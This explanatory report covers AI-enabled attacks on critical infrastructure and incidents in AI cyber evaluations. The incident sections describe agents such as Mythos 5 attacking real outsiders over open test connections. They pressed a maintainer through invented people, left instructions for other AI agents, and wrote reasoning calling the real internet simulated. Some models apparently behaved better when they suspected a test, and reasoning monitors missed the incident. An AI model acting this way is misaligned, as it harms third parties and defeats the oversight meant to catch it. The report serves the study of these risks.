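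The evidence on this point is mildly reassuring. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from Sol's 85%, but the score for avoiding detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This fits AISI's result if "fully hardened" means better protected than Zero Energy, which is plausible given what the range lacked.

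Attackers who use a model also lose less when they are caught than those who break in themselves. A human intruder risks arrest and may lose months of preparation. Someone running a model from another country may lose an account and one attempt that cost $168, and can start again the next day. An alarm protects the owner for longer if somebody uses it to find and fix the weakness than if they only stop that attempt.

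### How long before anyone can run such a model

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and it vets people who want fuller access for security work. Open-weight models are not subject to such conditions, so infrastructure owners have roughly until these models catch up to prepare. After that, anyone will be able to use the same abilities without supervision.

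In July 2026 AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months. It had measured six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

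If the lag stays the same, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra between about January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its July figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even seven months might not be long enough for a hospital or council that sets its budget once a year to buy replacement equipment, let alone install it.

AISI also estimates the length, in hours of expert work, of the longest tasks a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That rate suggests that an open-weight model four to seven months behind the best model can handle tasks about a third to a half as long. The estimate depends on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend.

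Open-weight models are also cheap. A run of 100 million tokens on the corporate range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model. An attacker content with badly protected networks could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

### Old flaws and Project Glasswing

AISI planted the weaknesses in its first ranges, but models also find real ones that people overlooked for years. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos to search important software for flaws. The finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, according to gentic.news, citing Anthropic's documentation. These flaws existed long before April, and users had been relying on nobody finding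 them.

By June about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, as Davison reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). Anthropic also searched open-source software and keeps a public list of what it finds. By early October this search had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the backlog to a shortage of human reviewers.

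Fixes came much more slowly. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks security flaws, counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's list in November, of which only 217 (about 0.6%) were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The list also included 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service.

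These figures understate how many flaws were fixed. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen notes that the list covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The number of unfixed flaws is also uncertain, because humans had not reviewed most of the findings. But so many more flaws were found than fixed that fixing is clearly the slower part of the work.

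Well-staffed projects can fix flaws quickly. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a very widely used operating system, had patched more than 1,000 flaws in one month. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Horne attributed the growing danger to "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" rather than to new ways of attacking.

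### Who gains from finding the flaws

Finding a flaw is the same task whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Defenders have some advantages, since they can search their own code before release and a single repair can protect everyone who installs it. They can also look for mistakes in how they set up a system. Over two weeks, AISI staff used frontier models to search a test version of their own cloud platform, and they found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

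But defenders have to make repairs without breaking anything else, and they often need permission to try. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). At the time, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

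By late November this had changed. The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and linked it partly to cheap and capable open-weight models. Martin (2026) noted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses involved were new. So for now, organisations that install updates promptly and control access well are avoiding much of the danger, but the models let attackers exploit neglected systems more quickly than before.

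Owners gain the least when they can't install updates, either because the manufacturer has gone out of business or because the equipment has to run for years without interruption. Suppose a web browser and an old pump controller share some code, and models find 100 flaws in it. If the code's developers repair 90, the browser may have only ten left within a few weeks. The controller still has all 100, and 90 of them are now easier to exploit because the published repairs show where they are.

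Models can also find flaws in this sort of equipment. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, November 2026) describes flaws in internet-connected devices, including some in critical infrastructure. After the April test, AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs. Owners of controllers that no longer receive updates can't follow the advice to install them, so they depend on keeping intruders from reaching the controllers.

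## Industrial controllers and the Monterrey water utility

Water utilities, factories and power stations run much of their machinery with programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that can stay in service for 20 years or more. PLCs and the computers that program and monitor them are called operational technology, to distinguish them from office IT. Many PLCs carry out any command they receive over a network, no matter who sent it. Their owners accepted this because they assumed that outsiders could not reach the controllers and would not know how to do much damage if they did.

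### What a controller does

Many times a second, a PLC reads its sensors, runs its program on the readings and switches machines on or off. At a water tank, the program might start a pump when the level drops below two metres and stop it at four. An engineer writes the program on a computer and loads it into the PLC, and operators follow the readings on a screen. An intruder who can rewrite the program can raise the stopping level from four metres to six and make the tank overflow. If the intruder can also change the readings on the screen, the operators may not notice.

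Controllers originally shared a cable inside one building. In 1979 Modicon, an early PLC maker, published a protocol called Modbus for such cables. A Modbus message contains a device's address, a code for the operation and some data, but no field for a password or signature. Anyone who could send a message then had already got past the plant's fence and locked doors. Newer controllers offer passwords and encryption, but owners often leave them off because older equipment on the same network may not support them, and because a forgotten password could keep an engineer from restarting a pump at night.

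Replacing a controller means stopping the process, rewiring a cabinet and retesting every function, so owners put it off for as long as the old one works. The Siemens models that attackers targeted in 2026 include the S7-300, which dates from the mid-1990s.

Many owners have connected their controllers to the internet. A small utility may have only a handful of staff to look after pumps spread over many kilometres, and a cellular modem lets a technician check a pump from home. Attacks on US water systems in July 2026 often came through PLCs connected directly to such modems, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026). Some owners don't know about the connection because a contractor set it up. Attackers can find these devices through services that scan the whole internet and list what responds.

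### Whether ignorance protected the plants

It has been easy for years to send a command to an exposed controller, but an attacker needs some knowledge of the machine to wreck it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* argues that this need for knowledge explains why physically damaging attacks have stayed rare. It draws on the security company Kaspersky's review of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations, only a handful of which reached the machinery.

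In one of them, an intruder at an Israeli food producer switched the valves of a refrigeration system to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The commands were simple, but the intruder apparently knew that liquid would ruin the compressors and which valves would let it in.

ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment plants, failed. Its authors wrote a working routine for spreading it on USB sticks, but the function that should have raised chlorine levels and water pressure only added text to a file. This fits the claim that they lacked industrial knowledge, though they may not have finished. ZionSiphon never ran that function, because an ordinary programming error made it delete itself first.

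An attacker's ignorance of the industrial process gives little protection against cruder attacks. An intruder who changes a controller's password can lock out its operators without knowing what the controller does. People can also break equipment by accident, as security researchers did in a test described below. An attacker's knowledge of the process affects how much damage an attack does more than whether it happens.

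A language model can supply the part of this knowledge that is in any engineering textbook, such as the fact that liquid damages compressors. But the details of a particular plant, such as which valve is number 14, are in its own drawings and control programs, which an attacker would have to steal first.

### The intrusion at Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026 an unidentified attacker broke into Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data. Gambit Security, which discovered the campaign, counted nine victims. It asked Dragos, which sells security products for industrial sites, to examine the intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area.

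According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker compromised the utility's office network in January 2026, before showing any interest in its plant. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run most of the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data and write it up in Spanish. Dragos examined more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The largest was a 17,000-line program that Claude kept revising as parts of it failed. The program used publicly known techniques, but Claude did in hours what would normally have taken days or weeks.

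The attacker told Claude to survey the office network but did not ask it to look for industrial systems. Claude found a server running a gateway, software that passes data between the plant and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. It identified the gateway's purpose and rated it a valuable target because of its link to critical infrastructure. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about industrial systems, so Claude seems to have singled out the gateway without the attacker's guidance.

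Claude then examined the gateway's login page and found that it relied on a single password. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, it searched the manufacturer's documentation, made lists of likely passwords and tried them in two automated rounds. Every attempt failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or saw any part of the plant's network.

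Dragos has a commercial interest in how people read this case. It advertises its monitoring platform on the page that offers the full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. The company concludes that preventive measures such as firewalls and passwords will become less effective on their own, and that owners also need to detect intruders inside plant networks. That may be right, but at Monterrey a preventive measure kept the attacker out of the plant. But Dragos also plays down some fears that would help its sales, saying that it has not seen AI carry out attacks on industrial sites by itself and that current models give attackers no new industrial abilities.

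### What the failed login shows

The failed guesses are little evidence of what Claude could have done inside the plant, because success at guessing a password hardly depends on skill. There are about 3 × 10²¹ possible passwords of 12 random letters and digits. At 1,000 guesses a second, any model would need about 100 billion years to try them all. If the utility had kept a factory password, even a weak model could have got in. Help Net Security attributes the failure to the utility's good passwords, but Dragos doesn't explain in its account why the guesses failed.

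The barrier between the office and the plant held, but it was weak. Apparently, anyone inside the office network could open the gateway's login page, so only a password protected the gateway. People write passwords in emails and shared files, and an agent that can read thousands of these messages and files may find a password it could never have guessed. A stricter design would stop office computers from reaching the login page. Some plants go further and use hardware that allows data to flow only from the plant to the office.

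Claude helped most by drawing attention to the gateway. Dragos points out that far more attackers specialise in office IT than in industrial systems. Suppose 1,000 intruders get into utilities' office networks in a year, and one gateway in 20 has a password they could guess. If 1% of the intruders notice the gateway, ten will try it and on average fewer than one will get in. If models identify it for 80% of them, 800 will try it and about 40 will get in, even though the gateways and their passwords are the same.

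A skilled human intruder might also have noticed the gateway, and a curious one could have looked up the product's name. Monterrey is also a single case, and the models involved are now old. Claude made these attempts some months before any model completed AISI's simulated industrial range. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice from a security body for water utilities, reaches much the same conclusion as Dragos. It says AI makes plants easier to attack by speeding up existing techniques, but has not introduced new ones "yet".

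### Attacks that needed no software flaw

At other plants, an attacker can reach the controllers without first getting through an office network. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued jointly with six other US agencies in April and updated in July, describes attacks on PLCs exposed to the internet. The attackers rented servers abroad, ran the manufacturers' programming software on them and connected to badly configured controllers. The controllers accepted these connections as they would one from the plant's engineer, so the attackers didn't need to exploit a software flaw.

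Since at least March 2026, these attackers had disrupted controllers at government facilities, water systems and energy companies. They copied the control programs, altered or deleted parts of them and changed the values on operators' screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become unsafe without anyone being warned. At one victim, the attackers left most of the program working but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. This suggests they understood something about the process, which they could have learned from the copied program.

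In late July attackers hit water systems in several states at once. Some utilities told people to boil their water and switched equipment to manual control (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Minnesota officials said the attack had targeted more than 30 systems in their state alone (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later counted more than 100 exposed water systems targeted that month. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* mentions changed passwords and reassigned network addresses, which take no knowledge of water treatment.

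The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, so the attackers targeted fewer than one in 1,000. The damage was also limited. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported that the attackers affected water pressure in some towns. It helped that the utilities could run the pumps by hand, but a utility with few staff can't do this indefinitely.

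ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, on one group of the attackers, which is linked to Iran. The group spent 18 months assembling servers and the engineering software for several makes of controller. A similar campaign that began in November 2023 compromised at least 75 devices, long before AI models could run an intrusion. Exposed controllers are therefore at risk even without better models, though a better model could shorten the next group's preparation.

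Attackers had begun to use AI to target industrial controllers by August 2026. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning with four other agencies, describes scripts written with AI and disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts target exposed Siemens controllers through known flaws and weak or unchanged passwords. The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools. They judge that the attackers are mostly gathering information and preparing for later attacks. Experts who spoke to Sabin agreed that AI saves attackers time and study but doesn't fundamentally change how they break in.

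The agencies' main advice is to take controllers off the internet. For Rockwell's controllers, the FBI and its partners also advise turning a physical switch on the device to its "run" position, which blocks changes to the program over the network. However good an attacker's AI model is, somebody has to go to the cabinet to turn the switch back. This is also inconvenient for the utility, whose engineers have to go to the cabinet to update the program.

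### Two tests with Claude

In summer 2025, researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* explains that they wanted to reconstruct known kinds of attack quickly, so that defenders could test their protections. They built software that turned plain-language instructions into a series of attack steps, and they gave Claude some ready-made tools. The laboratory estimated that this cut the work from several weeks to three hours.

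If "several weeks" means three weeks of full-time work, Claude needed about a fortieth of the time. But this is the laboratory's estimate, and the researchers had already chosen the attacks and built the tools. When one tool failed to get around a Windows security feature, Claude switched to another known method. That shows persistence with ordinary computers, which industrial sites also use, but it reveals little about how well Claude understands water treatment.

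Defenders benefit from reconstructing an attack because they can repeat it after each change to their protections. If a reconstruction takes three weeks, a team can do at most about 17 a year, but if it takes three hours, the team can do two in a working day. A small utility without such a team would benefit only if someone else ran the tests and the utility could afford the repairs.

A second test, by the security company Forescout, used a real controller. Water utilities are among the users of such controllers, according to Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*. Forescout's researchers had earlier written an attack on one programmable logic controller (PLC), and they asked Claude to adapt it to a different model of PLC. Claude succeeded after eight hours, at a cost of $536, according to Paganini (2026), in *$536 and 8 Hours*. AI-written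 code later destroyed the device by accident.

ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes a researcher working with Claude at each step, and one session that produced an attack that didn't work. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the first Claude model could crash the controller but not take it over, and that the researchers then switched to a more capable model. If so, the more capable model took over a controller that the first could only crash. But the researchers had also learned from the first attempt, which may partly explain the later success.

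### The FBI's warning of December 2026

On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations in "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement". Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau did not identify the victims or the attackers. The warning is weak evidence of attacks on industrial controllers, because the US government uses "critical infrastructure" broadly and the FBI aimed its advice particularly at organisations with online applications, cloud services and systems open to customers or suppliers.

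It does show how much of an intrusion attackers can now automate. Tools such as ARTEX cover every stage from the first scan to the theft of data, and they combine several small configuration mistakes to gain administrator privileges, according to Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026). An FBI alert from November, reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says ARTEX lets attackers with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. Some intrusions gained privileged access in less than three hours. The developer took ARTEX down in October, but others had already copied it.

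The FBI wants organisations to let software isolate affected systems automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards. That makes sense for an office computer, but at a plant, cutting off a controller at the wrong moment could itself stop the water supply, so operators need to work out in advance which connections they can safely cut.

### Security levels based on the attacker's skill

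IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, defines four security levels by the kind of attacker each should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker's methods | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
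| 4 | Sophisticated | Extensive | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

Each level adds requirements. For logins, a level 1 system has to identify its users, and a level 2 system has to identify each one individually. Level 3 adds a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, for anyone connecting from an untrusted network. Level 4 requires the second proof on every network. A gateway that relies on one shared password would therefore meet only the level 1 login requirements, however strong the password is.

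An owner chooses a target level for each part of a plant after assessing the risks, then compares it with the level the installation achieves. Suppose that in 2020 a utility chose level 2 for a pumping station, because it expected no attackers with industrial skills, and installed everything that level requires. By 2026 a cheap tool lets someone with only general skills produce working attacks on the station's controllers. The station still meets every level 2 requirement, but its likely attackers now resemble those in the row for level 3. If the utility reassesses the risk and raises its target to 3, the unchanged station will be one level short.

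It is uncertain how far this has already happened. The Forescout test cost little, but specialists guided it, so Claude did not supply all the skill. The FBI's phrase "minimal technical expertise" describes attacks on ordinary IT systems, where models have had far more practice. Models don't make attackers more determined, but determination matters less when an attempt takes an afternoon. The table has no row for attackers with industrial skills, few resources and little motivation, and cheap models could make such attackers common.

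Raising every target by one level would be expensive, and many old controllers can't meet the requirements themselves. The standard lets owners compensate with protection elsewhere, for example by putting a remote-access system with two-factor authentication in front of an old PLC. Some level 2 measures still work as well as before, such as strong passwords, which are as hard for a skilled attacker to guess as for an unskilled one. Owners could therefore start by strengthening the protections that relied on attackers not understanding the equipment.

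### When the owner adds AI to a plant

Plant owners can create a similar problem by connecting a model to their controllers. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies note that plants mostly use narrower machine learning near the machinery, for example to predict when a pump will fail. Language models, they say, are more common on the business side, where they work on data exported from the plant. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

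The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way back in. If the owner later installs a better model, it can draw more from the same data but still can't send a command. If a model can write to a PLC that doesn't check who is sending a command, the PLC will accept commands from a model that has misread a sensor as readily as from an engineer. Any limit has to come from software or hardware placed between the model and the PLC, and it has to restrict the commands themselves, for example by blocking any command to set a pump above a certain pressure, whichever model sends it. Some engineers would rather rely on a mechanical relief valve, which works even if an intruder controls the PLC.

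Under the principles, owners should also keep people responsible for important decisions and make sure the plant can run without the AI system. In July 2026, utilities that could still work their equipment by hand had a fallback. Staff who rarely operate equipment manually may forget how, especially if the AI system handles routine adjustments well for several years.

AI could also help a small utility protect itself. The attackers described by the FBI changed the values on operators' screens, and software that compares tank levels, flows and pump power could detect when the displayed values are inconsistent. The software would only need to read the data and alert a person. It would work best with readings that don't pass through the compromised controller, which may require extra sensors.

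A utility may get its first AI model through a supplier's software update. The agencies advise owners to ask suppliers which products contain AI and to insist on being able to switch it off. A large power company can put these demands in a contract, but a town with one water engineer will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms. The town may not find out that the update also let the model change settings.

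## Internet access in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI decides what AI agents can reach when it tests them on its cyber ranges, whereas a small utility may have little say over what a supplier's AI model can reach. AISI used to give the agents open internet access to let them download tools and to match the access a human attacker would have. In July 2026 some agents used the connection to target real people and organisations outside the test.

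According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Organisations rarely admit publicly that their assumptions about model capabilities have become outdated, so AISI's account is unusually direct evidence of how this happens.

### The tests and the alarm

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It set each agent a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The agents worked inside virtual machines that isolated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most that each model could do, as it also did in its later test on Zero Energy.

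On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It had also invented several people and was using them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

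Staff then went through every run and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Besides the attack on the project, agents sent deceptive messages to real people and left hostile instructions where other AI systems might read them. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

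### What 122 runs can support

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate, assuming the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
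| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | under 1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If Mythos 5 and Sol had been equally prone to this behaviour and the runs had been independent, Mythos 5 would have accounted for at least nine of the ten runs only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. If only four of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong independently, the same calculation gives about 25%, which would be weak evidence of a difference between the models.

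The other five models had no incidents, but this is weak evidence that they would not misbehave, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in one run out of five would still have about a 13% chance of completing nine runs without an incident. The count of 19 actions is also a poor measure of how often misbehavior occurs, since most of them were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

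If AISI's staff left the internet connection open because they assumed a tested model would not target outsiders, the sample refutes that assumption. One clear case would have been enough, and they had several. They could not tell from these runs how often a model would do this with other tasks, or with the safeguards on.

### An assumption about conduct as well as ability

AISI's explanation refers to advancing capabilities, but its decision to leave internet access open also depended on how it expected the models to behave. AISI had not told the agents to avoid targeting people. It explains that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that nobody had given the agents any rules about what they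 must not do on the internet.

An older model might have seemed well behaved only because it couldn't open an account on a code-sharing site or write a convincing message to a stranger. AISI would have had no reason to find out whether such a model was unwilling to attack outsiders or just unable to.

AISI was among the organisations best placed to notice the change in ability, because it had measured the change on its own ranges. About a year before the incident, it had written in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that more capable models are harder to evaluate safely. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations. But these cyber tests allowed internet access by default, so nobody had to reconsider it when a new model arrived. AISI now wants someone to justify the access each time.

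### The other causes

AISI names several causes besides the open internet connection. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, which gave it a reason to look outside the test. But faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went outside the test even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

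Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, either. AISI's general security monitoring raised the alert, but it detected the unusual traffic only after the agent had been acting on the internet. A monitor built for the test might have flagged or blocked the first unsanctioned action.

A later AISI experiment gives some idea of what an explicit ban could have achieved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was on the real internet.

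With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it kept attacking in three of 25. An explicit ban would therefore probably have stopped most of the attacks, though this one was in a summary, which is an unusual place for a ban, and one in the original instructions might work better or worse. Information about the victim had much less effect. With several of the additions in place, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked.

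### What limited the harm and what AISI changed

The maintainer refused the malicious change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment built for such files, so it could do no damage. The agents did not try to break out of the virtual machines into AISI's other systems. AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful. A better model might write malicious code that a busy reviewer accepts.

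AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to tighten controls on internet access, introduce live monitoring and review how it designs its tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that by 1 October 2026 it had made these changes and could resume most of its testing. AISI no longer deliberately provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests. It also promised to check that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

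A complete ban on internet access would be simpler, but the test could then understate the danger, because an agent without the usual tools may do worse than a real attacker using the same model. A list of approved sites only partly solves the problem, since GitHub hosts many of the tools an agent might want and is also where the agents approached the maintainer. AISI could let agents read such sites but not post to them. It could also put copies of the tools inside the test network, though staff would have to guess which ones an agent would need.

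### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic had a similar problem in tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It describes four incidents, across seven runs, in which four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. The same outside partner had built all the tests. Each model was told it was offline, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledges this kind of fault in its own test environments, where a few models also took offensive action in the real world.

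Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately given its agents the connection. An engineer could have discovered the open connection in Anthropic's tests by inspecting the network at any time, whichever model was running. The same inspection at AISI would have found everything working as planned, so to see the problem, somebody had to ask whether the plan still suited the latest models.

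Anthropic's error predates its newest models, as the earliest of the four incidents took place in January 2026 with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found the other three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Those three incidents covered six runs, or about one in 23,500, whereas AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12. The two rates are not directly comparable, because many of the models in Anthropic's transcripts may never have tried to go online, and the company was looking for serious cases. Still, they suggest that an open connection alone seldom leads to an attack.

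OpenAI also had an incident in July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Isolation and conduct

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. On 30 July, the company said Claude had attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. The models' written reasoning did describe the internet as simulated, but Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased towards whatever would let the model continue with its task. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real.

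The models in these incidents also behaved differently from one another. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. In later simulations, it attacked much less often if there were signs that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped as soon as it worked out that the systems were real, although it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the same situation. Mythos 5 stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

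Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models were inclined to do. AISI takes a similar view of its own tests, and wrote in an October post that test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected" (AISI, 2026). It is also far easier for an engineer to check whether a connection is closed than whether a model will behave well.

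The objection to relying on isolation is that it sometimes fails, as it did in Anthropic's tests, and that many organisations deliberately connect agents to the internet to make them more useful. Anthropic therefore also argues that Claude should behave appropriately when the other protections fail.

These positions are compatible, since the risk depends on both how often isolation fails and how often the model attacks when it does. Suppose a laboratory carries out 10,000 test runs and isolation fails in 1% of them, so 100 runs can reach the internet. A model that attacks outsiders in 60% of such runs would do so 60 times, and one that attacks in 1% would do so once. The laboratory could also keep the first model and improve its isolation until it fails only once in 10,000 runs, which would reduce the expected number of attacks to 0.6. Someone who can't choose or retrain the model can still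 reduce the risk by improving isolation.

The two protections can also fail together if one relies on what the model writes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

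### Newer models with the same access

Anthropic then recreated parts of the incidents in simulations to see how newer models would act in the same position. One simulation was a faulty challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. As far as this test can measure, an owner would have reduced the risk by replacing Mythos 5 with either newer model, even without fixing the faulty set-up.

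AISI's larger experiment suggests the same for Anthropic's models but not for OpenAI's. Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated cyber challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also examined the reasons stated in runs where a model made no attempt, but these are only indicative because many runs contained a mixture of reasons.

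| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
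| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

All three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in one of AISI's 300 runs, yet Anthropic found harmful behaviour about 30% of the time in its own test. The tests used different tasks and counted different actions, and the rate evidently depends a great deal on both. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

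The newer Anthropic models may also have behaved better because they suspected that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models raised it much more often. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10% of the rest. Its measured attack rate would be 1%, but its rate in real work would be 10% if it didn't suspect a test there. AISI could not separate the effect of this suspicion from that of better alignment. Anthropic did find that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate evaluation, which is some evidence that alignment improved.

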